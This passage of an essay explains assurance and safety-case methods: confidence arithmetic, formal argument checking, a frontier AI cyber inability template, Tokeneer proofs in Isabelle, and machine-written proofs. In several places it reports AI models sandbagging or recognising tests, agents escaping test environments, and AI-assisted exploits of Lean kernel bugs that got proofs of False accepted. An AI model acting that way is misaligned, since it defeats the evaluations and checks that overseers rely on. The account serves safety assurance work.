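Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss two other measures. I. J. Good used the logarithm of P(E|C)/P(E|not C) in wartime codebreaking, and Keynes's measure is the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C). If an expert moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) after seeing the evidence, Keynes's measure is 0.26 in base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm.

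Probability theory also gives a rule for choosing a second piece of evidence:

```
P(C | E1 and E2)     P(E2 | C and E1)
----------------  =  ----------------
   P(C | E1)            P(E2 | E1)
```

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises confidence in the claim. It is largest when E2 is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given E1 alone. Another 10,000 paths from the same generator would probably pass whether or not the tool was safe, so they add little. An analysis of how the source code handles links could add much more.

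All these probabilities are human judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against a rigid numerical threshold and are happy for assessors to apply the ideas informally. Much of the benefit comes from having to estimate P(E|not C), because the assessor must then think about how an unsafe system could pass.

### Adding up doubt

A developer might also want one number for confidence in the top claim. Suppose a claim needs five sub-claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.99^5, or about 0.951. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is 0.95, because in the worst case no two sub-claims are false together and their 0.01 probabilities of being false add up to 0.05. With a hundred such sub-claims, the probability is about 0.37 if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

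CLARISSA could pass such numbers up the tree by adding doubts or multiplying confidence. Awkwardly, both methods lower the total confidence whenever a claim with some uncertainty is added, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out in applying Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI case. Conversely, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged, removing a whole branch of the argument and its evidence raises the total, though the remaining steps may then no longer be deductive.

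Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. If two kinds of evidence address the same concern, the method multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. The method then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the old problem has partly returned, because adding the static analysis reduced confidence.

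If the sub-claims cover separate hazards or components, the new method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each. In one example, two hazards and their combination account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the corresponding sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average is 90.5%. For five equally important tools at 0.99 each, the average would be 0.99. But if 0.99 is the probability that each tool is safe, and C1 requires all five to be safe, the guaranteed minimum probability for C1 is still 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older approach for some steps, such as a response plan in which every stage has to work.

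Scepticism about such numbers is well founded. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. By altering the inventors' own examples, they got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute these results to measuring confidence and checking the logic at the same time. They apply their new method only after people have judged the argument sound, and they report that it avoids these counterexamples.

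### Rushby and Graydon on formal arguments

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon had already questioned whether formalising the argument itself was worth the effort, partly in response to two papers by Rushby. In 2010, Rushby proposed translating suitable parts of a safety case into symbolic logic so that a theorem prover could check them, freeing expert reviewers for questions that only people can answer. In 2013, he went further and wrote that evaluating a safety argument "can – and should – largely be reduced to calculation". A reviewer could, for example, remove an assumption and see where the proof failed. Provers had caught subtle flaws in Rushby's own formal proofs, but he acknowledged that the idea's value depended on whether faulty logic was a significant danger in real safety cases, and he called for experiments.

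Graydon searched four digital libraries and found 20 papers that proposed formalising safety or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none of the six had substantial evidence for this. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis.

The central objection is that a prover checks an argument's form and not its meaning. Graydon gives a short program which states that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. Desert Bank is a financial company, but the program validly derives that it is next to a river because the same term, "bank", is used for both meanings.

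Real assurance cases seem to contain mostly errors of this second kind. Only one of the papers in Graydon's survey, by Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl, tried to show that machine checking would solve a problem that actually exists. It relied on Greenwell and colleagues' study of three published cases, so Graydon went through the 45 fallacies which that study found:

| Fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Reasons that do not suit the claim | 16 |
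| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Missing key evidence | 5 |
| Irrelevant material that distracts the reader | 5 |
| Generalising from too few examples | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming the whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

None of these is strictly a fault of logical form. A prover would reject a conclusion that the formal premises do not support. But an author could add a rule that reviewed and tested code always meets its deadlines, and the prover would accept it. The study also did not show that human reviewers overlook the kind of error a prover can find.

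Making steps deductive may also just move the doubt to the premises. In a typical safety argument, the premises are that engineers looked for hazards competently and that they dealt with all those they found, and the conclusion is that the system is safe from hazards. An author can make this deductive by replacing the first premise with "engineers have identified all hazards", but nobody can be sure of that either. Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that the doubt is now visible, so a reviewer can challenge it. Graydon's other worry is readability, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use safety cases have never learned symbolic logic.

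Assurance 2.0 accommodates many of Graydon's objections. The English text stays in the case, people judge every step, and complicated proofs are done outside the argument and enter it as evidence. The prover therefore does much less than Rushby envisaged in 2013. CLARISSA's queries are partly meant to catch the informal errors in Greenwell's list. For instance, an adequacy rule can detect missing key evidence if an expert has written one. Ambiguity is harder to catch, because someone would have to notice the two meanings of "bank" before giving them different names.

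Graydon proposed experiments that could settle the matter. One group of volunteers would look only for informal fallacies while another looked for both formal and informal ones, which would show how much time automated checking saves and how many formal errors people miss. Other volunteers would read formal and informal versions of the same argument, to compare their speed and understanding. The 2019 survey *Assurance of System Safety* still described it as unclear whether formal arguments increase confidence. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who wrote and evaluated cases with CLARISSA in avionics and nuclear power, but had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors reviewers found with or without the solver.

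## The cyber inability argument: which steps of a frontier AI safety case can run

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first detailed templates of its kind. It uses decomposition and substitution, two of the building blocks in Assurance 2.0, to show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create unacceptable cyber risk. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system could not do the harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards instead, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest of the three and because developers already relied on it, often without writing it down. Buhl and colleagues had sketched a shorter argument of the same kind a month earlier,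 without claiming that it would be sufficient or sound.

### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

The template works down from a claim about risk to a claim about a test result. A shortened version looks like this:

```
C1.1  Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
 |
 +-- C2.1  It gives attackers no uplift in conventional attacks.
 |    |
 |    +-- C3.1  It cannot uplift a technical non-expert who attacks
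 |    |    |    critical national infrastructure.
 |    |    |
 |    |    +-- C4.1, C4.2  It stays below the threshold on two task suites.
 |    |    |    +-- C7.1  It did not score above the apprentice baseline.
 |    |    |    +-- C7.x  The testers drew out its full ability.
 |    |    |
 |    |    +-- C4.x  The tasks and thresholds are adequate.
 |    |
 |    +-- C3.x  The choice of risk models is adequate.
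 |
 +-- C2.2  It poses no risk of novel attacks.
```

The claims that end in "x" are side-claims. A program has nothing to compute for C1.1, because Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" numerically. They thought tying test scores to a numerical level of risk would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet provide.

C3.1 is an example of a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker is someone like a data analyst, with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, and with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is to find and exploit vulnerabilities. "Uplift" means the AI system makes this person as effective as an attacker in a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' professional experience.

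Nobody can let a model attack real power stations to find out, so the developer uses proxy tasks. In the template these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system has to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag", in a target computer. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. A grader only has to compare two strings, so C7.1 can run as a short program:

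```
for suite in [discovery, exploitation]:
    if score(model, suite) > apprentice_baseline[suite]:
        return FAIL
return PASS
```

A developer could run this after every model update and withdraw support from C7.1, and from every claim above it, whenever the check fails. But the program needs settings that the claim doesn't mention. For example, AISI reports scores on 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per attempt. The number of attempts allowed can change whether the same model passes. If one success is enough and attempts are independent, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it with five attempts and an 89% chance with ten.

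Chance also affects the score. If a model scores 45% on 70 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so scoring below an apprentice baseline of 50% does not show that the model is weaker than an apprentice. A stricter check would require the top of that range to be below the baseline.

The score also measures the system working alone, while C3.1 is about a person using it. The template therefore lets developers combine several set-ups, including experiments in which volunteers attempt the tasks with the system's help. These experiments measure uplift directly, but they are expensive and hard to design well, so a developer could not repeat them every night.

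### Attacks that nobody listed

C3.x, the side-claim about the choice of risk models, is much harder to automate. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. It gives three example methods (exploiting vulnerabilities, targeted phishing and writing malware) and defines three kinds of target. That makes 63 combinations, and the template works through one. A program could find combinations with neither a test nor a written reason for leaving them out, but it could not detect a type of attacker, method or target that the template had missed.

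Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest risk models as a shortcut. They argue that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is plausible but not certain. A model whose suggestions are mostly wrong might be useless to a data analyst, who cannot tell which ones are right, but still save an expert weeks of work.

The definition of uplift leaves out some of these cases. It counts only a move to a higher tier, so no system can uplift a well-resourced nation state, which is already in the top tier. A check that applied the definition literally would pass however much the system helped such a state. The definition also leaves out a criminal group that launches a hundred times as many attacks at its old level of skill. Goemans and colleagues list the volume of attacks as a subject for further research, along with AI systems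 that attack without human involvement, which they considered speculative in 2024.

Even the completeness claim in the cyber inability argument, which is presented as a matter of logic, has a gap. The claim depends on every attack being either conventional or novel. But the glossary defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities in currently unknown ways. An attack using a technique that researchers have described but no attacker has tried would fit neither definition. A theorem prover could expose the gap if someone formalised both definitions as written, but not if they formalised "novel" as "not conventional".

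A developer can ask outside experts to review the list, but some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so the template suggests working with government agencies that know about them. Goemans and colleagues call this general uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

### Tests that stand in for attacks

C4.x requires the tasks to predict success in real attacks and the thresholds to separate one tier of attacker from the next. Capture-the-flag challenges differ from real attacks because they always contain a flag to find and usually have no defender who notices the intruder and locks the account. To set the thresholds, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the system. Experiments can measure this, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals.

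The developer also has a commercial reason to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A total score can hide an important strength. For example, a model that solves every web challenge and no cryptography challenge might score 50%, but it would still be very helpful to an attacker who only needs to break into a website. A program could report scores by type of task, confirm that each task has a human baseline and check that an outside reviewer approved the selection. People would still have to judge whether the tasks resemble the attacks that matter.

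C7.x concerns a different doubt, that a low score may mean the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Under the template's most demanding standard, testers give the model tools, improve the software around it and fine-tune it on examples of successful attacks until further effort brings little gain. A program could check in the test log that the last few rounds added less than, say, one percentage point to the score. But scores can also level off because the testers have run out of ideas. A nation state might get more out of the model by training it on a private database of vulnerabilities, and someone could publish a better method next month.

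The template recommends watching public leaderboards for such improvements. A program could do this and mark C7.1 as out of date when similar models start to score higher, even if the developer's own model has not changed. It would not detect improvements that attackers keep private.

The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of the time. They expected fine-tuning to bring out most hidden abilities, though they listed ways it could fail. The assumption has since become harder to defend because some models can recognise a test.

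### A seven-day limit and a number for it

No test score supports C2.2, because a developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template's evidence for it is instead monitoring for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. The emergency protocol would not work for a model that anyone can download. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries out Assurance 2.0 on this branch and supplies an argument with invented figures.

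The argument has two main claims, that a novel AI-enabled attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days and that the developer can detect such an attack and take the model offline within that time. The second claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. These add up to seven days, so the plan has no slack, and a side-claim states that the steps follow one another without delay. A program could time each step in a drill and add up the results.

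The study attaches two defeaters to this part: novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol. The first part also has a weakness, because it relies on a claim that no earlier novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after detection, which leaves out losses before detection.

The study then assigned illustrative probabilities to the seven elements of the second part:

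| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh element, the side-claim about delays, has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying the seven confidences gives about 0.17 for the fragment. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. For the fragment to reach 95%, each element would need about 99.3%.

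The same arithmetic is more useful for comparing defeaters. If the developer refuted the defeater about undetected attacks, and confidence in the detection evidence rose from 0.6 to 0.85, the result would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the defeater about executives would raise it only to 0.20. The study combines each gain with the likelihood that the defeater is true and the effort needed to investigate it, and concludes that the team should investigate detection first. A program could keep this ranking up to date, but people would still have to guess the inputs.

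To make the guesses more repeatable, the researchers prompted 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as experts in various fields. The instances gave estimates, received a summary of the group's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 general forecasting questions, the final estimates were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers then used the procedure on the eight defeaters in the original template. The final estimates were between 62% and 73% that each of seven defeaters would hold, including secret attack methods, biased choice of tasks and attackers with better training data. The estimate for the eighth, a model that hides its abilities despite fine-tuning, was 19%.

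Over ten repeat runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but 50 instances of one model can share the same mistake. It is also unclear what a developer should do with a 69% chance that "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". The defeater is almost certainly true of some attacks, and the developer needs to know whether those attacks would change the decision.

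Applying Assurance 2.0 to novel attacks raised a deeper problem. The method requires a risk assessment of any remaining doubt about the monitoring. But the developer needs monitoring because nobody can describe the attacks in advance, so nobody can say how likely or harmful they are.

The study concludes that such probabilities can help compare versions of an argument but cannot establish an absolute level of confidence in C1.1, and that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators is a more realistic aim. Practitioners seem to share this doubt about numbers. Of 19 interviewed by another team, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

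### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues single out C2.2 because the template supports it directly with evidence and gives no argument. CAE allows an author to leave out an argument that readers will find obvious, so the objection is weak as a point about notation, but the argument here is not obvious. The three pieces of evidence suggest that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, which is a different claim from "no risk". The 2025 study had to supply the missing steps, which were among the most doubtful in the case.

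Another complaint is that frontier safety cases define hazards inconsistently. Some cover only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides. An automated check would make this problem worse, because it would apply whatever threshold its author had chosen without showing that anyone had questioned it.

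Feakins and colleagues also share the Nimrod review's worry that safety cases can become mere paperwork, which they call "paper safety". They argue that frontier AI developers, who justify safety cases by pointing to the method's record in other industries, lose that justification if they leave out the risk management behind the record.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it has separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A cyber case with this structure might include a decision to filter exploit code out of the training data. A program could confirm that the filter ran on the data for the deployed model, but people would have to judge whether it removed enough.

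The critique is weaker where it compares AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers design an engine to a specification, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on testing, even if it begins with the first design decisions.

### Claims that follow a changing model

Lee and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, start from this difference. They reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. In response, they propose templates for recurring problems. The template for systems that keep changing has the top claim "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim by following a fixed procedure for changes, comparing the new version with the old one, and keeping live safety measurements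 within preset limits.

Most of this could run automatically, but comparing versions needs care. The template's criterion is "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks. Suppose each version faces a fresh set of 200 test cases, and the failure rate rises from 3% to 5%, then 8%, then 12%. With so few cases, a standard test finds no significant change at any of the three updates, although the rate has quadrupled. Comparing the last version with the first would reveal the decline, as would a fixed limit on the failure rate, which is why the template's measurements with limits matter.

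Another CSIRO template covers numerical thresholds. When there are several, the developer must declare in advance how to combine them and explain which takes priority if they conflict. This would suit the cyber argument, where a model might stay below the baseline for finding vulnerabilities but exceed it for exploiting them.

Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules. No correct scores exist for comparison, so the case claims only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

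On 200 synthetic bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the AI 2.8% of the time, a difference of less than one bid if each bid counts once. The paper sets a limit of 5% but applies it in two ways. The template compares the limit with the difference between the old and new processes, which here is −0.2 percentage points. The case study compares it with the new process's own rate of 2.8%. Both checks pass, but anyone turning the case into code would have to choose one, because they can give different results. If a model update raised the rate to 6%, the case study's check would fail, but the template's would pass because 6% is only three points worse than the human reviewers' rate.

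The developer could keep the 200 bids and their human scores, and rerun the AI reviewer on them after each update. This would detect a change in how often it agrees with people, but not a bias it shares with the human reviewer, since both would agree on the wrong score. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system with continued monitoring, but the two percentages measure consistency and provide little evidence of fairness.

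### The inability claim in 2026

By 2025, the claim that models could not help a novice attacker was weakening. AISI found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025, it also tested the first model that could complete tasks intended for experts with more than ten years' experience. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete autonomously doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, an almost sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

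In 2026, frontier models broke into real systems during tests. C3.1 is no longer credible for the strongest models, so their developers need arguments about control or trustworthiness instead.

An automated version of C7.1 could have given early warning of part of this. Once scores passed the apprentice baseline, the check would have failed and the developer would have had to stop relying on inability. The timing would have depended on the baseline. AISI uses "apprentice" for tasks that require less than a year's experience, while the template's apprentice has one to three years, so a program that matched the two by name would have compared the models with the wrong people. The check would also have needed human scores on the same tasks, because a 50% success rate alone does not show whether a model is better than an apprentice.

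The check would not have shown that a model might attack a real system on its own, because it measures what a model can do when a tester asks. A model that never leaves the test environment can still score high. The risk models would not have helped, since each starts with a human attacker. The monitoring under C2.2 would not have helped either, because it is meant to catch attacks that use the deployed system, and the break-ins happened during tests. A developer has to run tests of this kind to obtain the score for C7.1.

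The objection of Feakins and colleagues is strongest here. A safety case that justifies only deployment includes no claim that the tests are safe, but one that covers development could include the claim that a model under test cannot reach outside systems. Code could check part of that claim. Before each test, a program inside the test environment could try to connect to a harmless outside server and cancel the test if it succeeded. The program would check only the routes its author had thought to try, and a capable model might find others.

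## Isabelle/SACM: an argument inside a proof assistant

A program that tries routes out of a test environment can find a hole, but it cannot show that there are none. A mathematical proof can cover every route, at least in a model of the environment. Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, where they define the system, state a theorem about it and prove it, often with the help of automated search. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of the logic. It applies the same checks whether the proof was written by an expert, a student or an AI model.

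*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes two early successes from 2005, both using the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq). Georges Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem, whose original proof had relied on computer calculation, in about 60,000 lines. CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C language, came with a proof that it translates programs correctly.

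Rushby (2014), in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, gives an assurance case two purposes, reasoning and communication. The reasoning should approach the standard of a mathematical proof, but people must also be able to understand, explore and challenge the case, so a safety argument has to do more than pass the proof assistant's kernel.

### Arguments as programs and arguments as documents

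D-Case in Agda, a Japanese project from the early 2010s, concentrated on the reasoning. D-Case is a notation derived from GSN. Agda is a programming language and proof assistant in which a claim is a type and a proof of the claim is a program of that type. In this style, the step below C1 in the file-editing agent's case is a function that takes a proof of C2 and a proof of C3 and returns a proof of C1:

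```
step : C2 -> C3 -> C1
top  : C1
top  = step e1 e2
```

Type-checking the program then serves as a review of the argument. If the developer deletes `e2`, the program no longer type-checks. But Agda cannot run a test, so the author has to postulate (declare without proof) that the test report establishes C2. The author can postulate `step` too. If the developer then weakens C3 to cover deletions but not changes, a real proof of `step` would fail, but with a postulated `step` the program still type-checks and the argument has the same flaw that CLARISSA would miss.

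Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, gave more weight to communication. A file in the proof assistant Isabelle is a document that can mix text, definitions and proofs, and Isabelle rechecks it as the author types. The team added commands for the elements of SACM. A claim in Isabelle/SACM is part of the document and not a formula in the logic, so it can be an ordinary English sentence. Shortened and reworded, part of a case looks like this:

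```
Claim     meaning   assumed  "The formula FSFR1 captures requirement SFR1."
Claim     verified           "The model satisfies @{const FSFR1}."
Artifact  proof              "Isabelle's proof of this is @{thm FSFR1_proof}."
Evidence  e1   from proof  to verified
```

The parts that begin with "@" are links that Isabelle checks. For the link in `proof`, Isabelle looks for a theorem called FSFR1_proof and reports an error if there is none. If a change to the model breaks the proof, the theorem disappears, so the artefact that refers to it fails, and so does the evidence link that refers to the artefact. The author sees the errors at once and cannot leave an English sentence citing a proof that no longer works.

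The link shows only that a theorem of that name exists. An author who mistakenly linked to HOL.refl, a theorem in Isabelle's library stating that everything equals itself, would get no error. Isabelle/SACM also does not check whether one claim follows from another. In the team's published case, the listing gives "the station meets SFR1" as a premise and "the formula holds" as the conclusion, although in the accompanying diagram the second claim supports the first. Isabelle accepts the reversed link because both ends are claims.

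### Tokeneer: three theorems and the sentences around them

The case concerns Tokeneer, a station that controls entry to a secure room. A user inserts a card, and the station checks its certificates and usually reads a fingerprint. When the user removes the card, the door unlocks. The original developers, led by Praxis High Integrity Systems, wrote a formal specification and argued partly in prose that it met six security requirements. Their work passed an independent assessment at level 5 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products.

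Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 top-level operations. They proved three of the requirements:

| Requirement | What the theorem states | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFR1: the latch is unlocked only if the station possesses a valid user's card or a guard's card | When the latch goes from locked to unlocked, the station has accepted a user's credentials or a guard is present | The user has already taken the card back, so "possesses" must include a stored copy of its data |
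| SFR3: an alarm sounds whenever the door is insecure | If the latch is locked, the door is open and a set delay has passed, the alarm is on | Whether an open door is "secure" during the delay |
| SFR6: settings and the floppy disk change only while an administrator is logged on | With no administrator's card in the reader, no operation changes either | A card can be in the reader before anyone has logged on |

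For SFR1, the proof works backwards from an unlocked latch. Only two operations can unlock it: a normal entry and a guard's override. A normal entry requires the station to be waiting for the user to remove the card, and the card to be gone. Neither condition involves certificates or fingerprints, so the proof also needs the fact that the station reaches this waiting state only after accepting an authorisation certificate or a fingerprint. The team had to show that every operation keeps this fact true.

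The original specification did not state it. Its developers knew some such facts were missing but thought adding them would be "very time consuming" and do little for assurance. By 2019, better automation had made the work practical. According to the case, Simon Foster proved the theorem for SFR1 between 2 and 10 April of that year.

SFR2 requires the time to be close to a user's permitted hours when the door unlocks automatically. The team could not prove it in its original form. That formula considers an operation during which the station's clock never advances, so a statement about time can hold trivially. A meaningful version would have to include the step that reads the clock. The team left the two remaining requirements, about audit records, for later work.

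For each requirement, the argument divides "the system meets the requirement" into the same three claims: the model of the system is right, the formula expresses the requirement, and the model satisfies the formula. Only the third can be a theorem. The team gave the second, called `meaning` in the listing above, SACM's "assumed" status because people have to review it.

The theorems are also about the specification, not the program that runs on the station. Foster and colleagues did not cover the steps from specification to design and from design to code, and earlier researchers had found defects in the code. The alarm theorem concerns a variable inside the station rather than the alarm itself, and the published step that passes internal values to the physical devices covers only the latch and the display.

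### What one machine-written proof covers

Proofs about real code used to take far more work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

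The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test calls the library through a small test program, and the proofs cover 239 of these programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). This guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

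Suppose one of the libraries reads XML files. The proof rules out a crash on any file under 64 megabytes, including files that no fuzz test would have generated. But the library could misread every file and still satisfy the theorem, as long as no assertion failed. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, or the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop.

Turning existing tests into theorem statements saved people from writing a specification for each library. Theorem had set out this idea in an earlier project, *lf-lean*, in which people write one specification generator for a whole class of tasks, so their work does not grow with the number of tasks.

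The proofs are too long for anyone to read. They run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A reviewer therefore has to rely on the kernel and focus on the theorem's statement.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

A fuzz test and the theorem made from it use the same test program, but they support different claims. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the difference in terms of logic. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken its safety rule. Anyone can check a single case by running the program for s steps. Safety is the statement

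```
for every input x and every number of steps s:  not Viol(P, x, s)
```

Logicians call this a Π₁ ("pi-one") statement. A passed test confirms it for only one input and one number of steps, so no finite list of passed tests can prove it. The opposite statement, that some input leads to a violation, is Σ₁ ("sigma-one"), and an attacker can prove it with a single exploit.

A more capable AI tester does not remove this asymmetry. Kang and Kim prove that, under mild assumptions, any program that generates test inputs, combined with any rule for when to stop, will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. The result follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A better generator finds more violations before it stops, but finding none still does not prove that a program is safe.

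Their main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment where its agents were working. The agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

Real computers have finite memory, so a program could in principle check every state. This is impractical because a machine with n bits of memory can have up to 2^n states, and n is in the billions. Bounded model checking explores every run up to a fixed length. It covers far more than a list of tests but establishes nothing about longer runs.

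Under Kang and Kim's definition, a statement is assured only if it has a proof, which excludes the kind of evidence that most safety cases use. Passed tests can support a claim that failures are rare, as long as the test inputs resemble those the system will meet. That condition is reasonable for a traffic-sign camera on ordinary roads, but it fails when the inputs are chosen by an attacker or by a capable agent trying to escape.

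### An invariant proof for the edit tool

Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property of the program's state that always holds. Suppose the agent's edit tool has four operations:

```
start:      target = none;  checked = false
choose(p):  target = p;     checked = false
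check:      if target is inside the project folder:  checked = true
write:      if checked:  write to target
```

A violation is a write to a target outside the folder. The invariant is "if `checked` is true, then `target` is inside the project folder", and the proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because `checked` is false.
2. No operation destroys it. `choose` sets `checked` to false, `check` sets it to true only for a target inside the folder, and `write` changes neither variable.
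3. The invariant rules out a violation, because `write` acts only when `checked` is true, and the target is then inside the folder.

Each part concerns one state or one operation, so nobody has to follow a complete run. Together the parts cover runs of any length, because the invariant is true at the start and every operation keeps it true.

Suppose a programmer deletes `checked = false` from `choose`. The agent could then get approval for a file inside the folder, switch to a file outside it and write to that file. The second part of the proof fails at `choose`, where the error is. The test of 10,000 outside paths could still pass if the tester restarts the tool before each path, because `checked` then always begins as false.

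Finding the right invariant can be hard. If the second part fails, the program may be unsafe, or the invariant may only need strengthening, as the facts in the Tokeneer specification did. Kang and Kim add that some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. They recommend designing a system so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

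### What a safety proof still assumes

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Kang and Kim identify four places where a system with a valid safety proof can go wrong.

One is the checker. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper. He was not worried about models inventing false proofs, because getting one past the checker would be "virtually impossible". The following summer, people several times got false proofs past the checker in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

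On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get a proof of "False" accepted, and any statement can be proved from False. Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, comparator, was not affected.

The next bug did get past comparator. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But the developers acknowledge that Kumar showed one proof could get past both checkers by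 also exploiting a separate bug in nanoda.

Lean has since fixed another bug that let it accept a false proof, and nanoda had accepted the same proof. Kang and Kim report that adversarial testing by AI found three more soundness problems in the kernel, and that an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of False. A second checker is still worth running, particularly one that shares little code or design with the first. It matters more when AI writes the proofs, because a model trained to get its proofs accepted could learn to exploit a bug in the checker.

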